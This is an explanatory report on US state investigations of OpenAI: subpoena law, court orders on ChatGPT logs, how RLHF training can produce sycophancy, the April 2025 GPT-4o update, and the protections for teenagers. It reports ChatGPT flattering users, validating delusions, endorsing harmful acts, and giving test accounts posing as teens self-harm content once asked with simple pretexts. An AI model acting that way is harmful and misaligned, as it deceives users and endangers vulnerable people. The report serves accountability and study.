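Until April 2026, a company challenging a state subpoena in federal court also risked a ruling, in much of the country, that its challenge was premature because no state court had yet forced it to do anything. The US Supreme Court removed part of that obstacle in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, which was later renamed for a subsequent attorney general, Jennifer Davenport.

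First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. In 2023, the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed it for information including its donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers. His office wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether First Choice had misled them about what it does, according to Citizen Tribune's *Supreme Court bolsters donors' free speech rights*. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand would scare donors away and so violated its First Amendment right of association. Two lower courts ruled that it had not yet suffered an injury.

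The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 29 April 2026. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains Justice Gorsuch's reasoning that the demand itself could deter donors, even if no court ever enforced it. Because the demand ordered First Choice to comply under threat of punishment, the injury began when the demand arrived.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) settled only standing, the right to bring the case, and sent the dispute back to the lower courts without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. On 15 June, three days after New York served OpenAI, First Choice asked a federal judge in New Jersey to block the subpoena, as Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported. On the merits, a government that demands the names of an organization's supporters must show that the demand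 is closely connected to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it.

OpenAI would struggle to use this ruling against most of New York's subpoena, because advertising plans and retention figures don't reveal anyone's associations. Its best argument would arise if New York asked for users' identifiable conversations about religion, politics or sexuality. OpenAI could then say that the request would deter people from speaking freely. It might also argue that the way it designs a chatbot's answers is protected expression, but courts have not settled that.

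A company with a serious constitutional objection may have to choose its court early. If a state court rejects the objection, a federal court may have to accept the ruling, which First Choice's counsel called a trap in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026). Federal judges also often stay out of a dispute once a state has started its own enforcement case.

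King & Spalding, a law firm that represents companies in investigations, expects the ruling to help subpoena recipients bargain for narrower requests and better confidentiality. That bargaining power is probably the ruling's main value to OpenAI, because a state that wants chat logs quickly has a reason to accept anonymized ones if the alternative is a year in federal court.

### When the evidence is a private conversation

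While most companies' internal records are about their customers, ChatGPT's logs contain conversations with them, often about illness, family or despair. An investigator who wants to know whether ChatGPT flatters people can hardly avoid reading some of these conversations. The users are not accused of anything and usually won't know that anyone is reading what they wrote.

The copyright case has produced the fullest court rulings so far on handing over ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. In July the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI, which keeps tens of billions, offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted that number while reserving the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI instead offered to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved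 the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs asked for the full sample the next day.

Wang sided with them on 7 November. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that even conversations containing nothing from a newspaper article could matter, because they might support OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. She took users' privacy seriously but thought it was protected well enough by the small size of the sample compared with everything OpenAI keeps, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the lawyers could use the logs.

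OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that Wang should have chosen the least intrusive method. On 5 January 2026 Stein ruled that no authority required her to. He also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps, since users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He reviewed her rulings deferentially and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), which does not mean he would have made the same rulings himself.

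OpenAI says it complied, under tight controls on copying and printing. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. If the two sets don't overlap, the total is 108 million, close to the number OpenAI originally resisted producing.

OpenAI calls these demands an invasion of its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, countered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Both points have merit. The logs are available because OpenAI kept them, but its users still lose privacy when more strangers read them.

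The rulings help the states in one way, by making it harder for OpenAI to insist on choosing the relevant conversations itself. This matters for sycophancy because whoever writes the search decides what counts as flattery.

In other ways the states' position is weaker than the newspapers'. Wang was managing a lawsuit between private parties and could enforce her own restrictions. New York has not sued, and no judge is supervising its exchange with OpenAI unless someone asks for one. New York is also a government, and a 1986 federal law, the Stored Communications Act, limits how governments can obtain the contents of stored messages from certain online services, sometimes requiring a warrant. It is unsettled whether the law covers conversations with a chatbot, where the company itself supplies the replies.

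Anonymous samples may also suit the states less well. A random sample of 20 million conversations is enough to measure something common, such as how often ChatGPT endorses a bad plan. But if a dangerous kind of reply occurs once in ten million conversations, the sample will contain only about two. Investigators also need each user's age to compare teenagers with adults, and they need to link each person's conversations over weeks to see whether flattery brings people back. Keeping these details makes it easier to identify users.

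New York could avoid some of this by first asking for OpenAI's own studies and statistics. It could also get complete conversations from families who have complained and are willing to share them. These would show what ChatGPT can do, but people who complain are not typical users, so New York would still need OpenAI's records to find out how often ChatGPT behaves that way.

### One demand from Alabama's subpoena

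The full text of the subpoena that Alabama sent OpenAI on 20 August 2026 is public. It is separate from the New York text and concerns the break-in during testing. None of its sixteen requests is about advertising, children or sycophancy. But lawyers build these demands from similar parts, so it gives a fair idea of the work of answering one.

Request 8 in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) tells OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Request 9 asks for all documents relating to those concerns. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no date limit and isn't confined to the test that went wrong.

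Suppose an engineer wrote in a staff chat in 2025 that a test machine could reach the internet when it shouldn't. Request 8 would require OpenAI to give Alabama her name and contact details. Request 9 would cover her message, the replies, her manager's notes and any plan to fix the machine, because the subpoena defines "relating to" as relevant in any way. If the plan went through five drafts, each would count as a separate document.

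To find the requested documents, OpenAI's lawyers would ask which teams run tests, make sure nobody deletes those teams' messages, and search the messages. If they used search terms, they would have to list the terms in a data field attached to each document, which would let Alabama see how they searched.

If a company lawyer had replied to the engineer with legal advice, OpenAI could black out the reply, provided it logged the date, the author, the recipients, the general subject and the privilege it was claiming. The subpoena's technical appendix also forbids masking any part of a document, but the lawyers would probably resolve that apparent conflict in a phone call.

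The finished conversation would go to Montgomery as numbered page images, with searchable text and a note of whose files it came from and which request it answered. The subpoena allows delivery in batches, on labeled discs or hard drives, but sets one deadline for everything: 10 a.m. on 14 September, 25 days after the subpoena was issued. Someone at OpenAI would also have to swear that the search was diligent and complete, and that the company had withheld only the privileged material listed in the log. Alabama depends heavily on that oath because it can't search OpenAI's systems itself.

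OpenAI would have good grounds to ask Alabama to narrow request 8. The company employs people specifically to find faults in its models, and a literal reading of the request could cover most of them. Some might also hesitate to put a concern in writing if their names could be given to a prosecutor. Alabama could answer that the people who gave warnings are the best witnesses to what the company knew. A sensible compromise would start with concerns about the test that led to the break-in, over a fixed period, and extend to other tests only if those documents gave Alabama a reason to look further.

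## Establishing whether ChatGPT was built to flatter and hold its users

New York's subpoena covers sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. The most serious accusation the states could make about these two is that OpenAI let ChatGPT flatter users because flattery brings them back. To prove it, the states would have to show that ChatGPT flatters its users, that flattery makes people use it more, and that OpenAI knew this and accepted it. Any of these could be true without the others. The public evidence is strong that ChatGPT has flattered its users, but weaker that flattery keeps them coming back. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions concerns a single update in April 2025.

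The states could bring some claims without proving what OpenAI knew, but in many states knowledge raises the penalties.

### How training can produce flattery

A chatbot company first trains a model to predict text and then trains it to give answers people like. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. It then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

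A standard formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. Suppose a user makes clear that they believe antibiotics cure colds, and one answer agrees with them while another corrects them. If people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the formula gives it a score about 0.41 higher than the correction.

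A 60–40 preference sounds mild, but training can amplify it a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual training goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(β × score), where β stands for how hard the company optimizes. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. If the original model agreed with the mistake 30% of the time, the trained model would behave like this:

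| Optimization strength (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no further training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

So a company can end up with a flattering chatbot without intending to. The effect is smaller when the original model is confident in the correct answer. If it agreed with the mistake only 1% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise that to about 7%. Flattery should therefore be worst on questions without a firm answer, such as whether a business plan is good or who was right in a quarrel.

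The same mathematics reduces flattery, though, when people prefer to be corrected. Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, that answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real and common, but none of the reward models was OpenAI's, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism was in ChatGPT.

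They also suggest that the problem should be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may mark down a correction. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

Investigators could answer much of this from OpenAI's training data. They could ask for the pairs of answers in which one agreed with the user and the other corrected them, and count how often people preferred each kind. They could also ask whether OpenAI tried the obvious remedy of subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a mistake. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would return the chatbot to 30%. The penalty only works if software can reliably detect agreement, which is hard when a chatbot endorses something through tone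 or omission. But if OpenAI tested a penalty that worked and dropped it because people used ChatGPT less, records of that decision would be very valuable to the states.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failure of this kind in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The attorneys general used almost the same words to define sycophancy in their December letter, so OpenAI would have trouble objecting to that definition.

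The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The relative weight of the signals matters because they can conflict. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point higher than a flattering answer, while thumbs-up ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% and the ratings for 20%, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights, which would be an obvious thing to request.

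OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing a small group of users who got the update with users who kept the old version. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the staff who talk to each new model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

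Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more damaging version in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told them that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

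The two accounts agree on most points but differ on one that could matter legally. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If staff were discussing sycophancy by name on Slack before the launch, that statement was at best incomplete. If they set up the Slack channel after users complained, or used vaguer words, the messages are consistent with OpenAI's statement. The messages are dated, so this is one of the easier disputes for investigators to settle.

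Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

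But the rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, whose gains in math, science and coding the company wanted to keep. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI nevertheless told the public on 2 May that users now had a version with "more balanced responses". That may have been true compared with HH. Still, the states may care more about the months that followed than about HH, which lasted only a few days. OpenAI could say it didn't see the April problem coming, but that would be harder to say about GG, which its chief executive had already criticized in public and which stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

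After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its hands-on testers. It also planned an optional early testing phase. Outsiders can't tell how well it has kept these promises. The reviews of each launch since May 2025 would show whether the new test has ever delayed a release and, if it hasn't, who overruled whom.

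### How much ChatGPT flatters people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports the most careful outside measurements of flattery by AI models. They counted how often eleven models, when asked for personal advice, explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

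They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In answers that took a clear position, the models endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful or dishonest acts users described, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

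Reddit readers' moral judgments are imperfect, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgments. The bigger limitation for the states is that these averages cover several companies' models. If every chatbot flatters, it is harder to argue that OpenAI chose something unusual, though that does not excuse the company.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the failed update, according to their earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They also tested GPT-5, which was supposed to be less flattering. So the problem they measured wasn't confined to the April update.

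The Washington Post tried to measure flattery in real conversations. *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, by De Vynck and Merrill, covers English-language chats from June 2024 to August 2025 that users had made public by creating a link. ChatGPT began its answers with words such as "yes" or "correct" nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as it began with "no" or "wrong".

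This ratio is weak evidence, because "yes" is the right answer to a request for help with a letter. People who share their chats may also differ from other users. Some individual conversations are more revealing. In one, a user asked about American car exports and got plain statistics. When the user then asked about Ford's role in "the breakdown of America", ChatGPT changed its tone and said Ford had "killed the working class". The reporters picked striking examples, so these show that ChatGPT can adapt its opinions to the user, but not how often it does.

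The evidence that OpenAI has reduced the problem mostly concerns people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers from an updated GPT-5 with answers from GPT-4o. The updated model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and 39% fewer in difficult mental health conversations, including those with signs of psychosis or mania. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, which is respectable for such judgments but leaves room for doubt about the rating of any single answer.

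The improvement was even larger in the company's automated tests of emotional reliance, where the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the version released in August. But the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score poorly, and the scores exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use.

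Outside researchers also found improvements in GPT-5. A team from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did better in simulated crises but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

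ChatGPT probably became less likely to encourage a delusion between spring and autumn 2025. It is much less clear whether it became less likely to praise a bad poem or take someone's side in a quarrel, which is how most people would encounter flattery. All these measurements, including those Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026, were made no later than 2025, so they can't show whether OpenAI's later models flatter less. The sycophancy tests OpenAI promised to run before each launch should show whether they do. New York could ask for the scores of every model since May 2025 and any changes to the test, because a company can also improve its scores by making the test easier.

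### Whether flattery brings people back

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's behavior as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

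People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced their judgment just as much. Reminding users they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

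The study is good evidence that flattery affects people's judgment, but weaker evidence that it keeps them coming back. The 13% figure records what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they returned. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the figure may partly reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemned people rather than a liking for the flattering one.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint MIT and OpenAI study, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

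Daily use was 36 seconds longer with the engaging voice than with the other one, and the engaging voice was more expressive in general as well as more flattering. Most participants also did little more than the study required, which left less room for design to make a difference. The result is consistent with the idea that a warmer chatbot holds people longer, but the states would need stronger evidence.

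OpenAI's test of HH is potentially much better evidence, because it recorded whether real users returned. According to employees who spoke to the Times, they did. But HH had other improvements, and people might have come back because it was better at coding or remembered more about them. To separate these explanations, investigators would need a test of two versions that differed only in how much they flattered users.

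OpenAI may well have run a similar test. It says it often tests small changes independently before combining them, so it may have separate results for the thumbs-up signal. If that change alone increased both flattery and the share of people returning each day, the results would link the two more directly than any published study does. If it increased flattery but left the return rate unchanged, the accusation would be much weaker.

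The effect could also fade or reverse over time. Many users hated HH as soon as it reached everyone, and people may tire of a chatbot that praises every idea. But some users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. A/B tests often run for only days or weeks, so investigators should ask for retention data over several months, with heavy users reported separately.

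### Dependence, delusions and the heaviest users

Even if flattery raises use, more use isn't necessarily harmful. In the four-week study, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after allowing for how they had felt earlier. But participants chose how much time to spend. Someone whose marriage was breaking down might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, with neither causing the other.

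In the randomized parts of the study, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, so a warm personality isn't harmful in every form. Nobody in the study went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse off overall. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the study recruited 2,539 people, of whom fewer than four in ten finished. Those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

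Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million real conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection toward the chatbot or a need for its support. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over time. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, most users showed the signs about as often as before or less often, while a small group showed them more often.

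This matters for how the states choose their evidence, because an average over all users could make ChatGPT look harmless even if it was seriously harming one person in a thousand. The study also shows that by late 2024 OpenAI had software that could find many of these people without anyone reading their chats. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when disturbing conversations increased in early 2025, the company wasn't yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Investigators will probably want to know why OpenAI had not turned its research tools into a safety system.

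By October 2025, OpenAI was publishing estimates. The table applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

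Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They are also very uncertain because the signs are so rare. If five users in every 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found four of them and wrongly flagged three healthy people would report 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's estimate, even though three of its seven cases were mistakes.

Most importantly, the estimates include everyone who shows these signs while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, investigators could check whether, among the same users, the signs became more common after the March and April updates and less common after GPT-5. OpenAI may be the only organization with the data to do this.

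Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension and a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. It convinced a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet and urged him to warn national security agencies.

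By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. An adult who sues over a delusion has to prove that ChatGPT caused it or made it worse, and OpenAI can answer that the person would have become ill anyway. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5 to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That helps OpenAI's argument in any single case, but it also means that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect many of them to be vulnerable.

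A state usually has an easier task because it can argue that OpenAI misled the public about a known danger, or that the product was likely to injure many people, without proving exactly what caused one person's breakdown. The plaintiffs' complete conversations can still help the state a lot by showing whether ChatGPT introduced the delusion or only went along with it, and whether it ever tried to bring the person back to reality.

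### What OpenAI knew and chose

OpenAI had known for years that people could become attached to chatbots. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and staff argued over whether to allow this. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

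That quotation comes from a debate about another company's app in 2020, so it doesn't prove what the executives who approved an update in 2025 expected. A more relevant warning came from OpenAI's own researchers. In the spring of 2025, Phang and colleagues wrote that chatbots might exploit social cues, including sycophancy, to raise the ratings users give them. OpenAI later admitted that it had been studying emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its launch process. It also said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

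These admissions make it hard for OpenAI to claim that the risk was unknown, but they fit carelessness at least as well as a deliberate plan. In the April launch, the company seems to have trusted favorable numbers over vague misgivings, and it reversed the decision within days. To show that OpenAI chose flattery, the states would need a record that someone knew the model flattered people, saw that this raised the return rate, and approved it for that reason. The best places to look are the launch review for HH, the A/B results the decision-makers saw, and the discussion about keeping GG as the default.

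The evidence about business goals is more suggestive. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

In October 2025, when OpenAI already knew about the delusions and had released a safer model, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced unprecedented competition and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. Users can now choose a friendlier personality. The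 Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that Altman has often cited *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, as a guiding idea.

None of this proves that OpenAI went back to flattery. A company can gain daily users by making its product faster, cheaper or more accurate, and liking a film doesn't show how someone plans to run a business. But investigators can use the memo to decide what to look into next. They could ask which changes teams proposed to reach the 5% goal, which of those changes raised the return rate, and whether safety staff objected to any. They could also check whether managers' bonuses depended on meeting the goal.

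OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's addition of reminders to take breaks during long sessions is some evidence for its claim, since a company that only wanted people to spend more time would be unlikely to add them.

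Time spent and return rate are different measures. A person who opens ChatGPT every morning for two minutes of reassurance adds little to time spent but counts as a daily user. OpenAI could therefore be telling the truth about time spent while still rewarding the habit that worries the states. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines in A/B tests, and according to the Times, the daily return rate was part of HH's appeal.

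Whether the statement misleads people depends partly on how they understand it. An engineer might read "we don't optimize for time spent" as a narrow claim about one metric, but a parent would probably take it to mean that OpenAI isn't trying to get people hooked. If internal documents show that the company favored versions that brought people back more often, a state could argue that the statement was deceptive even if it was literally true, because the legal test for deception is the impression a statement leaves.

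Return rate can also be a good measure of usefulness, as Wong says, since people go back to a good dictionary too. OpenAI's choices when the two conflict are a better test of whether it built ChatGPT to flatter and hold its users. In April 2025, it followed the user metrics despite its testers' doubts, and later called that a mistake. If it has since held back a version because it flattered users too much, even though they returned to it more often, the record of that decision would be some of the best evidence in its defense.

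## Testing the protections for minors and older people

New York's subpoena covers OpenAI's activities related to minors and seniors. Since September 2025, the company has announced protections for minors, and outsiders have tested many of them. Some work well, but several that OpenAI advertised to parents failed in tests or were easy to get around. There is much less evidence on older ChatGPT users, because hardly anyone has studied them.

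A deception claim depends on whether a protection works as well as OpenAI led parents to expect, which outside testers can partly measure. A protection isn't illegal just because it sometimes fails.

### Teenagers on ChatGPT in 2025

Two-thirds of young people aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, according to a 2026 survey cited in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Four in ten mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot.

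The youngest children in that survey are below OpenAI's minimum age of 13. OpenAI also requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the institute found that the company doesn't verify this at sign-up.

In the summer of 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful content online, tested how ChatGPT would respond to children. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT often gave a warning and then answered. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes for one of the invented children. The center then repeated its 60 prompts to collect 1,200 answers, and judged 53% of them harmful.

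That percentage doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer, because the center wrote the prompts to find failures and decided for itself which answers counted as harmful. But a 13-year-old could easily think of the excuses that got past ChatGPT's refusals. Imran Ahmed, who runs the center, complained, "This AI keeps saying yes" (FOX 29, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). OpenAI replied that some conversations start out harmless and move into more sensitive territory, and that its work was ongoing.

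Common Sense Media had found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. At that time, Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers.

### The Raine case

Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court. Neither side disputes that Adam was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, or that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it over several months.

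His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him not to confide in adults and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. Their complaint, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification*, says ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when a trusted person might have sent him to a professional.

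OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, including the requirement for a parent's permission. The last argument may interest the states because OpenAI did not check whether minors had that permission.

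On the day the family sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This admission could help the family, but it concerns the product in general, not what happened to Adam. No verdict or settlement in the case is known, so his parents' account of ChatGPT's role remains unproved.

### The protections OpenAI added

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. In *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025), the Chinese edition of its announcement, the company said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off voice mode, image generation, memory or the use of the teenager's chats for training.

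A linked parent may also receive alerts. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The parent can't read the conversations, as OpenAI explains in its help article *ChatGPT for Teens*. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

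Everything on that list works only if a parent knows about the controls and a teenager agrees to them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute warned that such controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. Protections that start automatically therefore matter more for most teenagers, but OpenAI has to know who is a teenager to apply them.

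In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages. In July it extended parental alerts to cases where it had banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It also started showing teenagers more frequent reminders to take a break.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026, two months after New York served its subpoena. It's a set of filters, reminders and study tools, not a separate app or model, and OpenAI switches these on for accounts it believes belong to someone aged 13 to 17. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off themselves. Study Mode gives students hints instead of solving the problem for them. Parents can schedule Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode.

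In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders and wrote that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence on itself or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". The alerts went live on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement, and the institute found that OpenAI had not told parents when the new features became active. A parent who linked accounts in August because of the announcement could have wrongly believed an alert was in place.

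### How age prediction works and fails

Age prediction matters most for teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI's model considers a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the account, according to the company's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Its current help article, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics people talk about. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections automatically. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside age-verification company.

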